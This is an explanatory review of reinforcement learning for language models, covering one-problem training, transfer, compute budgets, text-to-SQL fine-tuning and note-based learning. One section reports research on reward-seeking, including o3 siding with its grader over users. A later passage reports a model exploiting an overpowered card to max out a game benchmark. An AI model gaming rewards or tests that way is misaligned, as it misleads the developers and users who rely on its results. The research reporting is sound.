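- **Derivation:** the 2 must have come from 2 or 7, and each 3 from 3 or 8. Three short steps give all eight answers.
- **Enumeration:** try whole strings until one works. One string in 125 does.

With ten digits, derivation takes ten short steps, while enumeration has to find the one string in about 9.8 million that works. Enumeration is therefore practical only on small problems.

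After training, the model used derivation on 85% of the problems that resembled its training set, but on fewer than half of those in the three hardest test sets. In most of the failures, it listed candidate strings until it ran out of tokens. (Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified the responses, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.) The model could use the better strategy, as it did on most familiar problems, but it often didn't apply it to the hardest ones, where it mattered most. So neither a lack of ability nor a badly designed reward explains the failures.

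Pang and Wang then changed half of the training problems to use functions in which each output comes from exactly one input. These problems were no harder overall, and they were less like the difficult tests because they asked for only one answer. But the share of derivation on the difficult tests nearly doubled, and accuracy rose substantially. Accuracy on the familiar problems hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the improvement.

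Their explanation is that an exact inverse makes derivation pay off more clearly. If $p(s)$ is the chance of success after the model has written text $s$, the advantage of the next token is the amount by which it changes that chance:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

A step that eliminates thousands of candidates raises the chance of success far more than one that rules out a single string. The paper shows that GRPO favours such steps on average, even though it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Cutting the length limit from 8,000 tokens to 5,000 also increased derivation, as did adding constraints on the digits. Both changes should reward efficient reasoning.

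The model used derivation most often when three quarters of the training problems had a single answer, but it was less accurate than with an even mix of single-answer and multiple-answer problems. It chose the right method and then made arithmetic mistakes, because it had had less practice at producing several answers.

The researchers also tested their models on ordinary mathematics without further training. The average over six benchmarks was 35.1% for the untrained model, 35.9% after the original training and 39.8% after the mixed training. That last gain is fragile because about seven eighths of it comes from nine extra correct answers on AIME and AMC 2023, which together have only 100 questions.

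### Other subjects

Wang and colleagues' training on one problem added three to eight points on ARC, a set of school science questions. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on one problem for 140 steps, or about 290,000 rollouts, then tested it mainly on other subjects, from physics to law.

They first tried seven problems from the MATH dataset, one from each branch of mathematics. They chose problems that scored 0.6 on the LIMR formula, the lowest that LIMR kept, because they expected higher-scoring problems to make the model specialise too much in mathematics.

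Li and colleagues then had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write about 500 candidate problems that combined physics, chemistry and biology. They used the answers on which these models agreed as labels. Another model listed the mathematical skills that each problem required, and Li and colleagues picked the problem with the broadest list.

The winning problem asks how many photons of 400-nanometre light are needed to break every hydrogen bond in a short piece of DNA. The piece has 30 bonds, from eight pairs with three bonds each and three pairs with two. At 20 kilojoules per mole, breaking them all takes $9.963 \times 10^{-19}$ joules. Each photon carries $4.970 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, so the ratio is 2.005. Two photons fall just short, so the right answer is 3, and the problem's label of 2 is slightly wrong, as the wind-pressure problem's label was.

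The table gives accuracy in percent. The "LIMR set" is the 1,389 problems selected from MATH. The general science and engineering questions come from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions.

| Subject | Untrained | 8,000 MATH problems | LIMR set | One prealgebra problem | DNA problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.4 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 38.3 |
| Physics | 4.4 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
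| Chemistry | 4.4 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Biology | 5.1 | 31.4 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| General science | 0.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Engineering | 3.7 | 8.6 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| Computer science | 3.3 | 25.8 | 35.1 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Other subjects | 9.6 | 23.4 | 31.5 | 33.5 | 32.4 |
| Average | 6.4 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 30.8 |

Putting a single algebra problem in the prompt, with no training, brought the average to 19.4%, about the same as training on 8,000 problems did.

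The untrained scores are suspiciously low. The general science, engineering and computer science questions are multiple choice, typically with ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A model that scores 0.0% on 557 such questions is almost certainly not giving answers the program can read. On the full version of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the untrained model scored 30.3%. Training on the DNA problem raised that to 37.6%, a respectable gain but much smaller than the jump from 6.4% to 30.8%. Training on the wind-pressure problem left the score almost unchanged, at 29.7%.

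Question format probably explains much of the lead over the larger training sets too. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the MATH set three times. On five benchmarks with open-ended questions, training on the DNA problem gave an average score of 29.4%, and training on the MATH set gave 29.7%. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the averages were 26.4% and 16.2%, so the DNA problem's whole advantage came from multiple choice. On SciBench, which has university science problems that need a calculated answer, training on the MATH set did slightly better, by 23.5% to 21.9%.

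Answers in the MATH set are numbers and formulas, so training on thousands of them may have taught the model to put a number in the box when a multiple-choice test required a letter. Qwen3-8B's results are consistent with this. Training on the MATH set raised its MATH500 score from 58.8% to 79.8% but cut its SuperGPQA score from 20.9% to 10.1%, about the level of guessing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.9% on GPQA-Diamond after training on the MATH set and 20.3% after training on the DNA problem, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Li and colleagues didn't compare these runs with one that rewarded only format, which would have been the most useful control.

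A version of the DNA problem that kept only the calculation, without the biology and chemistry, averaged 29.4%, close to the original's 30.8%. A version that kept the science but supplied the intermediate results averaged 26.6%. The problem's effectiveness seems to depend more on the calculation than on the mixture of subjects.

The paper also reports that training on a single problem helps most in subjects far from mathematics. In the half of the subjects least similar to mathematics, the best of the seven MATH problems beat the full MATH set by 14.5 points, compared with 7.7 in the other half. But this comparison uses whichever problem gave the highest test score in each subject, which inflates the lead. Some subjects also have very few questions, such as sociology, which has eight.

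Training on the DNA problem also worked well on two other Qwen models. It raised the score over all eight benchmarks from 28.0% to 34.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 25.1% to 34.9% for Qwen3-8B, and both results were better than those from training on the MATH set. It did not do well on OctoThinker-8B, which descends from Meta's Llama models, reaching 13.8% compared with 27.9% for the MATH set. That model's MATH500 score rose only from 8.6% to 14.0%. All the tests had fixed answers, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to writing, advice or other work that a program can't mark.

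### Long tasks with tools

None of the one-problem or majority-vote experiments described so far tested whether the gains carry over to long tasks with tools. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) examined which skills reinforcement learning improves in search agents, which answer questions by looking things up. Training had raised the agents' accuracy by up to 32 points.

Selvendran divided an agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Either the trained or the untrained model can fill each role, so there are 16 combinations. Running all of them shows how much using the trained model in each role adds on average.

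Better search queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, a larger share of the gain came from extracting the final answer. The models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families, had trained on searching itself, so this result doesn't test transfer, but it is a reason to interpret transfer tests cautiously. If an agent improves mainly at extracting and stating its answer, training on mathematics could produce some of the same gain without making the agent better at research.

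Pang and Wang tested Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that takes multiple steps and involves no tools. Ordinary training made the model worse over time. Results were better when the training also included smaller puzzles that the model had to solve in at most two moves more than the shortest solution. Sokoban has no equivalent of derivation and enumeration, and Pang and Wang treat the experiment as only suggestive.

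### Training on more tasks

If training on a narrow set of problems makes a model's behavior brittle, training on a wider set should help. The clearest measurement of this comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with a general-purpose model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained it in simulation to pick up household objects, using sets of 1 to 144 tasks, each of which paired an object with a scene. Before this training, the model succeeded about 30% of the time on every set.

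They compared three methods, two of which use a critic, a second network that learns to predict how well an action will turn out:

- **Imitation:** the model learns to copy its own successful attempts.
- **Selection:** the model stays the same, and the critic chooses the best of 32 actions that it proposes.
- **Critic-guided training:** the model learns to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

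Training on one task improved the robot's performance on that task but made it worse at picking up objects it hadn't trained on. With more training tasks, the two critic methods instead raised success rates above the untrained model's, by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 on new objects. The gains from imitation carried over far less.

Training on one object in 16 scenes helped in new scenes but hardly at all with new objects, while training on more objects helped with both. Gains on new objects were also larger when those objects resembled the ones used in training. With either critic method, practice on a spatula helped more with picking up a knife than practice on a box did. Critic-guided training sharply reduced success on wine bottles, which were absent from training, even when it covered 144 tasks. Selection raised success on them to 44%, perhaps because it left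 the original model unchanged.

Training on more tasks also meant more practice, because the robot made 200 attempts at each task. The 144-task run used 28,800 attempts and the one-task run only 200. Korniak and colleagues found that extra attempts per task didn't help much, so the number of attempts alone is less likely to explain the result. On LIBERO, a second set of simulated tasks that differ much more from one another, they found the forgetting but not the generalisation.

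One-problem training in mathematics didn't cause this kind of forgetting on its main benchmarks. Those benchmarks all require a worked solution with a boxed answer, so a model that learns to produce one on a single problem benefits on every test. Learning to lift one box doesn't give a robot a similar benefit across its tasks. This difference is a reason for caution both in applying the robot results directly to language models and in treating gains on six mathematics benchmarks as six separate cases of transfer.

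### What varied training favours

A strategy can work on many tasks without being one the developer wants. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whether or not the developer intended it.

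A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training has 30 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of any habit that earned a reward in it. One habit works in only one environment, and another works everywhere but starts out a million times rarer. If all 30 rounds use that one environment, both habits double 30 times and the general one stays a million times rarer. If the rounds are spread evenly over that environment and nine others, the specific habit doubles only three times, while the general one still doubles 30 times and ends up more than a hundred times as common as the specific one.

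The example works just as well if the general habit is checking one's work. Variety alone doesn't favor good general habits over bad ones, because both earn rewards everywhere.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant. The boundary between the cases where it does and doesn't is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism operates in real training.

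Evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that as a reinforcement learning run went on, OpenAI's o3 sided more with what it believed its grader wanted when this conflicted with what users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't necessarily make a model seek reward. The prediction is about the number of training environments, which neither test varied.

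## How companies train and adapt models in practice

Developers of the strongest models still train them on far more than a handful of problems. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December 2026 lecture (Lambert, 2026), estimates that reinforcement learning for such models uses about a million environments, and that the largest runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time. An environment is a task together with the software the model works in, such as a copy of a code repository, and a program that scores the result. Companies that adapt an existing model to one kind of work use far less data, about 2,500 examples in one well-documented case.

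### Training a frontier model

Lambert compares the computation that three models used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

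The last row is partly an estimate. Thinking Machines, which makes Inkling, disclosed how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert estimated the number. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of that time is spent generating rollouts, which uses the chips less fully than pretraining does. Even so, these problems could not easily account for a rise from a twentieth of pretraining to more than the whole of it.

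Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Reflection ran its reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement on a Korean developers' forum, gives the same figures and adds that performance kept rising as Reflection used more computation.

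Beam's 100 million rollouts are about 19 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero used, and 50 times as many as Wang and colleagues spent on one problem. Spread over Lambert's figure of a million environments, they would average 100 each. That figure describes frontier training in general, so Beam's average may be quite different. DeepSeek averaged about 26 rollouts per question. The production runs practise each of many problems a little, while one-shot RLVR practises a single problem many times.

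Even after all this practice, Beam scores below the top Chinese open models on a widely used test of command-line tasks, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Reflection's main selling point is that Beam finishes a task in fewer tokens, which makes the task cheaper.

OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to have shifted computation from pretraining to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Lambert reproduces a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which pretraining falls from 67% of the two companies' combined computation in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. SemiAnalysis estimated the figures for the later quarters, and neither company publishes a breakdown that would confirm them.

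### Why so many environments

Heavy spending doesn't prove that less would fail. A company that has trained on a million environments has little reason to repeat the run with a thousand, and even less reason to publish the result. Some of the spending is also based on a belief about what will work. Reflection AI, for example, says on its *Research* page that it is convinced reinforcement learning at scale will produce the next advance in capability.

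The need to avoid overfitting is a poor explanation for the size of these training sets. Wang and colleagues' model did about 1.4 million rollouts on the wind-pressure problem before it began to overfit. At that rate, 100 million rollouts would need about 70 problems. This estimate is crude, because a much larger model might overfit sooner and agent tasks are very different from a short calculation, but a million problems is more than 10,000 times as many.

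A bigger reason to train on many problems is that a commercial model has to repair software, operate a browser and analyse spreadsheets as well as do mathematics, and the robot experiments showed that practice on one task can transfer poorly to others. A long run also needs a supply of harder problems, because a problem gives GRPO no training signal once every rollout on it succeeds.

Companies also start reinforcement learning from a different kind of model. They now first put their models through mid-training on selected text and worked reasoning, and Lambert doubts whether a "true base model", with almost no ability to reason step by step, still exists. A model prepared this way has probably already learned to finish its solutions, so training on one problem would improve it less than it improved Qwen2.5-Math.

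In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on one problem produced between 58% and 95% of the gain from training on 1,209 problems. Researchers can reasonably call that striking, but a company competing for customers would pay a lot for the remaining 5% to 42%.

Building environments is a large part of the work. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* describes an effort to "massively scale" reinforcement learning for agents that click and type their way through websites. The first of the four problems it lists is data, which includes building synthetic "gyms", designing tasks and verifying success. The others are keeping the model's reasoning intact and making the training algorithm stable and sample-efficient. Simulated websites have practical advantages over live ones because software can reset them after every rollout and inspect them to check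 whether the agent actually made a booking.

Companies have adopted on-policy distillation, which needs no labels, to combine skills they have already trained into separate models. Lambert describes a recipe in which a developer trains a specialist model for each domain, partly by reinforcement learning, then uses distillation to teach all their skills to a single student model. Xiaomi introduced the recipe with MiMo-V2-Flash, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those trained this way. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the distillation step might need very few problems, but developers still need environments to train the specialists.

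### Adapting a model to one task

A business that wants a model to do one job has a much smaller problem. In December 2024, OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train its models by reinforcement learning on their own tasks, and said that a few dozen examples could be enough. *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning*, from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, reports large improvements from "relatively small amounts of training data" in two kinds of agent, personal assistants and agents that look up documents before answering. These claims show what suppliers think is possible, but a customer can't tell from them how many examples a particular job will take or how good those examples have to be.

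Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary English into a query in SQL, the standard database language, that returns the answer. For *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) drew 2,500 examples at random from BIRD, a public training set of about 9,500 questions with reference queries, and had SQL experts correct them.

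The experts found errors in 61% of the examples. More than half of the reference queries, which serve as the labels, were wrong. One question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its query counted those with over 10. A checker built on OpenAI's o3 was usually right when it flagged an error but found only about a quarter of the errors. The experts also missed things, and a second expert rejected 16% of the first round of corrections. Some examples took four rounds.

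The researchers then trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, and tested it on two corrected versions of a 498-question BIRD test. One version keeps the original questions, ambiguities included, and the other cleans those up too. (The first three rows follow from the differences they report.)

| Training | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 9,500 unverified examples, shaped reward | 74.4% | 80.0% |
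| 2,500 verified examples, ordinary reward | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 2,500 verified examples, shaped reward | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Training on nearly four times as many examples left the model worse than no training at all. In the Qwen2.5-Math experiments, even wrong labels raised scores, but Kimi-K2.6 probably had few bad formatting habits for training to correct, and the errors in BIRD tend to repeat. For example, many reference queries leave out DISTINCT, which stops a query from counting the same person twice. A model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. Wilson and colleagues' analysis predicts such damage, because errors that push the model in the same direction add up across a batch.

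Using fewer examples came with more work on each one. Zhu and colleagues set aside 15% of the verified examples to choose the best checkpoint, instead of using the test questions as Wang and colleagues did. That left about 2,100 examples for training. They did not compare smaller verified sets, and 250 carefully verified examples might have produced most of the improvement.

#### Repairing the reward

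The ordinary reward is 1 if the model's query returns the same result as the reference query. A query with different logic can return the same result by chance. In one case, the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. A program that checks whether two queries are logically equivalent rejected 32.8% of the rewarded queries, and this proportion did not fall as training continued.

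The shaped reward is therefore 0.8 instead of 1 when the results match but the equivalence checker finds a difference. GRPO's formula can magnify this small reduction. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group return the right result and the checker rejects half of them. The ordinary reward would make every advantage zero, but the shaped rewards have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the accepted queries get an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones get −1.

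A second change concerns background facts supplied with a question, such as a note that "sodium-free" means exactly zero sodium. The model sometimes ignored the note and chose its own threshold. Under the new rules, it must write out every such fact as a constraint and check the finished query against it, and the reward deducts 0.1 for each violation. In a small pilot, ignored facts accounted for 8 of 33 failures before the change and 1 of 23 after it.

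Voting over 16 answers brought the score on the original questions to 93.0%, which the researchers describe as human-level because people score 92.96% on BIRD. The human figure comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so the match is approximate. The commercial case depends on price as much as accuracy. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a post on the same work written with Thinking Machines, gives a cost of $0.56 per question with the vote. That was 12% to 15% of the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, which were less accurate and have both since been superseded.

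Clean labels also improved results on databases outside BIRD. On Spider2, a harder benchmark, a Qwen3 model trained on the verified set beat the same model trained on the unverified set by 11.8 points on one version and 14.0 on another. It still scored only 37.0% on the first version, so paying for expertise on one set of questions did not make the model reliable on harder ones.

### Physics research tasks

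Text-to-SQL answers are short and easy to check. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) tries reinforcement learning on tasks closer to research. BenchFlow, a company that builds benchmarks, started from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters, and trained it on tasks that physicists wrote. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash | Where the first score comes from |
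|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics | 1.5 | 7.1 | another firm's score, rescaled |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 4.8 | 10.0 | another firm's runs, with a shorter time limit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 35.8 | 37.9 | public leaderboard, with reasoning effort set to none |
| SciCode | 51.6 | 56.1 | another firm's score |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5 | 89.8 | BenchFlow's own run, same set-up |

The last column matters because the two models ran under the same conditions only on GPQA. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Feynman-0 Flash had 24 hours per task and ran in Claude Code, a program that lets a model use files and commands, while the baseline had 8 hours and a simpler program. The extra time alone might let an agent finish more tasks. On GPQA, the gain was 0.3 points, less than one question on a 198-question test, but GPQA asks for short answers and is the benchmark least like the training.

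*FrontierPhysics* (2026) describes the benchmark closest to the model's training tasks. The benchmark has 56 projects that 42 physicists built from their own research. For each project, an agent must read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. Feynman-0 Flash solved four projects. The baseline scored 1.5%, or about one project, so the apparent gain is roughly three projects. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model listed, scored 33.3%.

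Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because BenchFlow had finished all its original training tasks by the end of July 2026, before FrontierPhysics and the two Terminal-Bench tests came out. But BenchFlow also created FrontierPhysics, so its training tasks may resemble that test more than tasks written by an outsider would.

The better evidence for transfer comes from individual tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science, where BenchFlow ran both models itself. Over all its trials, Feynman-0 Flash solved six tasks that GLM-5.3-Flash did not solve in BenchFlow's run, and five of them were outside physics. But six tasks out of 70 is few, and repeated trials give a model more chances to succeed. The result is encouraging, but it is far from establishing BenchFlow's claim that environments written by experts are an "effective and scalable" way to train scientific agents.

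### Learning a game from ten attempts

A model can also improve from a few attempts without any training. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures this by having a model play a board game repeatedly and take notes between attempts. The research group chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it.

In July 2026, Epoch AI found no improvement over 30 playthroughs in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, all of which scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but only because they started higher. By December, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had become the first to improve substantially, and did so within ten playthroughs, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

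Epoch AI describes models improving through repeated play and note-taking, neither of which changes their parameters. In the notation used earlier, a model chooses an action with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters $\theta$, while notes change $s$, the text the model reads before it acts, so the same parameters produce different play. In a simpler case, Wang and colleagues found that a worked example in the prompt gave their larger model most of the improvement that training did.

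Learning through notes needs far fewer rollouts than GRPO. Ten playthroughs are barely more than one GRPO group of eight, enough for a single update that would hardly alter the model. A note can also hold more information than a reward, which only scores how well a game went. For example, a note can record that the model ran out of supplies on the third day because it took the mountain route, and the model can use that in its next attempt.

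The disadvantage of notes is that a model that starts a new game without them plays as it did at first, and long notes take up space in the limited text it can read at once. Training changes the model's parameters, which can affect every later task, for better or worse. Between July and December, the ability to use notes well came with new models, so companies may have spent a lot of money training it before anyone saw it work in ten games.

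Practice can also teach a model to rely on a flaw in a game rather than to play it well. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans.

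## What cheaper supervision would mean for the pace of AI progress

If labels became nearly free, the benefit would depend on their share of the cost of training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends 10% of its budget on answer keys, 40% on building tasks and 50% on computation. Free labels would let it do about 11% more training for the same money. If answer keys took 90% of the budget, it could do ten times as much. In the first case, progress would still depend on the supply of varied tasks, reliable checks, computation and the base model.

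### Varied tasks

Dwarkesh Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that more and better data has driven most recent progress. Patel treats reinforcement learning as one way to produce that data. Developers use computation to find rollouts that pass a check, then train the model to write more like them. This requires the model to have some chance of success to begin with, so companies also pay experts, hundreds for each skill by Patel's account, to write example solutions and grading rubrics. Answers to problems are only a small part of what these experts supply, so companies would still have to pay for most of their work even if labels were free.

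Patel estimates that models train on close to a million times as much data as people do. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. These figures give a ratio of about 50,000 to a million or more, so Patel's estimate is at the upper end of the range.

One objection is that evolution did our pretraining for us. Patel replies that the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to store a trained network. Another is that people also learn from sight and sound, but blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence with much less of that input. A third is that larger models need less data, and a brain has more connections than any model has parameters. Patel's answer uses the formula from the Chinchilla paper, an influential study of how a model's prediction error $L$ depends on its number of parameters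 $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

For a fixed amount of computation, the best balance between size and data satisfies $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large model would lose the middle term, and could reach the same error with less data by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the paper's exponents, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, that factor is about 8.5. So size alone can't close a gap of thousands or more, unless the formula fails far outside the range of models used to fit it.

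The one-problem experiments don't close this gap either. Wang and colleagues used fewer problems and labels, but their model still made 2 million attempts, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

Patel cites the short lag between open models and the best closed ones, only about four months, as further evidence that data matters most. Collecting a model's answers lets rivals copy its data but not its training methods. The short lag is suggestive, but methods also spread through papers such as DeepSeek's. Epoch AI likewise suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

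If the supply of varied tasks limits progress, models should keep improving fastest at mathematics and code, because programs can generate new problems in both. Training without labels would help little with open-ended work, since people would still have to write the tasks. Epoch AI found that the hard parts of building training environments are coordinating a growing number of task builders and keeping quality high. A small developer adapting an open model to one job needs much less variety and may already have suitable tasks in its own records.

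### Checks and resets

Some tasks are easy to check but hard to practise. Anyone can confirm that an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, yet agents that operate computers have improved more slowly than agents that write code. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that practice also has to be "grindable", meaning a model can repeat it many times from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. Developers can build copies of such websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel also mentions that pretraining includes less high-quality visual data and that video quickly fills a model's context, so the difficulty of repeating tasks may not be the main reason for slow progress on computer use.

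One-shot RLVR relies on resets even more than ordinary training does, because it repeats the same problem instead of using new ones. If each of Wang and colleagues' 2 million attempts had been a day-long negotiation with a customer, doing them one after another would have taken about 5,500 years, and the customer would have remembered the earlier attempts. Running a business or an election campaign is hard to repeat for the same reasons, and the result may take months or years to arrive.

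AI companies are betting that enough practice on resettable tasks will produce a model that can learn unfamiliar work within a single session. If so, inefficient training is affordable, because its cost is spread over billions of sessions. Epoch AI's board-game results, in which the newest models improved within ten playthroughs by taking notes, give this bet some support. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill and wants the lessons to reach the model's parameters. One candidate is on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees the text $c$ that it built up during a work session, and the student does not. In the notation used earlier for distillation, a token's advantage is

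$$A_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid c, s) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s)$$

Training raises the probability of tokens that the model came to favour because of its experience in the session. This doesn't require known correct answers, but it would build mistaken lessons into the parameters as easily as sound ones. In Patel's sketch of how this might work by the end of 2027, a user gives a week's work a thumbs up or down before the model learns from it, so the user would have to catch every mistake in the week with that single rating.

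If checks and resets are the limit, free labels would help most in mathematics and code, where software can check an answer and start again immediately, and least in open-ended work. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), a talk on training agents for practical work, discusses substitutes for automatic checks, such as language models that grade answers, rubrics built from searches and records of real code changes. Labels from a grading model are almost free but not necessarily reliable, and the model in training can learn to write answers that score well without being right.

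In Zhu and colleagues' database experiment, training on a large unverified set made the model worse, while training on a smaller corrected set improved it. A developer with a small budget should probably spend it on checking examples before collecting more.

### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human supervision would hold AI back even if it cost nothing. If an expert grades an agent's plan before anyone tries it, the agent can't discover a better plan that the expert underrates. They want rewards to come from the consequences of the agent's actions, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant or the measured strength of a material for an agent that designs materials. A neural network would combine such measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would be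 used to correct the network over time, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, which by their account started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more. But Lean checks a proof quickly, and the system can then try again, whereas a change in exercise may take weeks to affect someone's heart rate, and nobody can return that person to their earlier state for another attempt. Patel's point about resets applies to most of Silver and Sutton's proposals outside mathematics and code. They accept that real-world trials take time, and suggest that this could slow AI self-improvement.

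In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called using synthetic data to get past the limits of human text "a big mistake". His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. To generate it for a drone that navigates by echolocation, experts would first have to work out what realistic data looks like, while the drone could learn from its own flights.

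The interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers had to keep fixing those simulators whenever they didn't match reality. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data* cites a finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that synthetic data does damage when it replaces human data but not when developers add it to human data. It also reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that distilling human writing is a legitimate route to capable AI, even though animals learn differently.

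Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous, and that a pretrained model is a useful starting point for learning from experience. The experiments so far favour this view. Absolute Zero needed no human problems, but it did need a base model pretrained on human code, and reinforcement learning achieves very little when a model never succeeds. Sutton does not object in principle to starting from prior knowledge. He objects that a model's parameters stop changing once it is deployed, and cheaper labels during training would not change that.

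### Computation

Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently, partly because a long rollout yields so little information. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) supports this with OpenAI's published charts for its o1 model. Using 100 times more computation to answer questions raised o1's AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

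At the second rate, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the computation (3.6 tenfold increases), which Ord rounds to 10,000. The rounded figure fits a chart for the later o3 model, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as computation increases 10,000-fold.

Early gains were still cheap because companies began with so little reinforcement learning that a tenfold increase barely changed the total cost of training. The table shows how this changes as reinforcement learning's share of the total grows, with the cost of pretraining set to 1.

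| Reinforcement learning | Total | Total after ten times more reinforcement learning | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1.7 (Beam, in GPU-hours) | 2.7 | 18 | 6.7 times |

Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended. He also estimated that matching the jump between two generations of GPT would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

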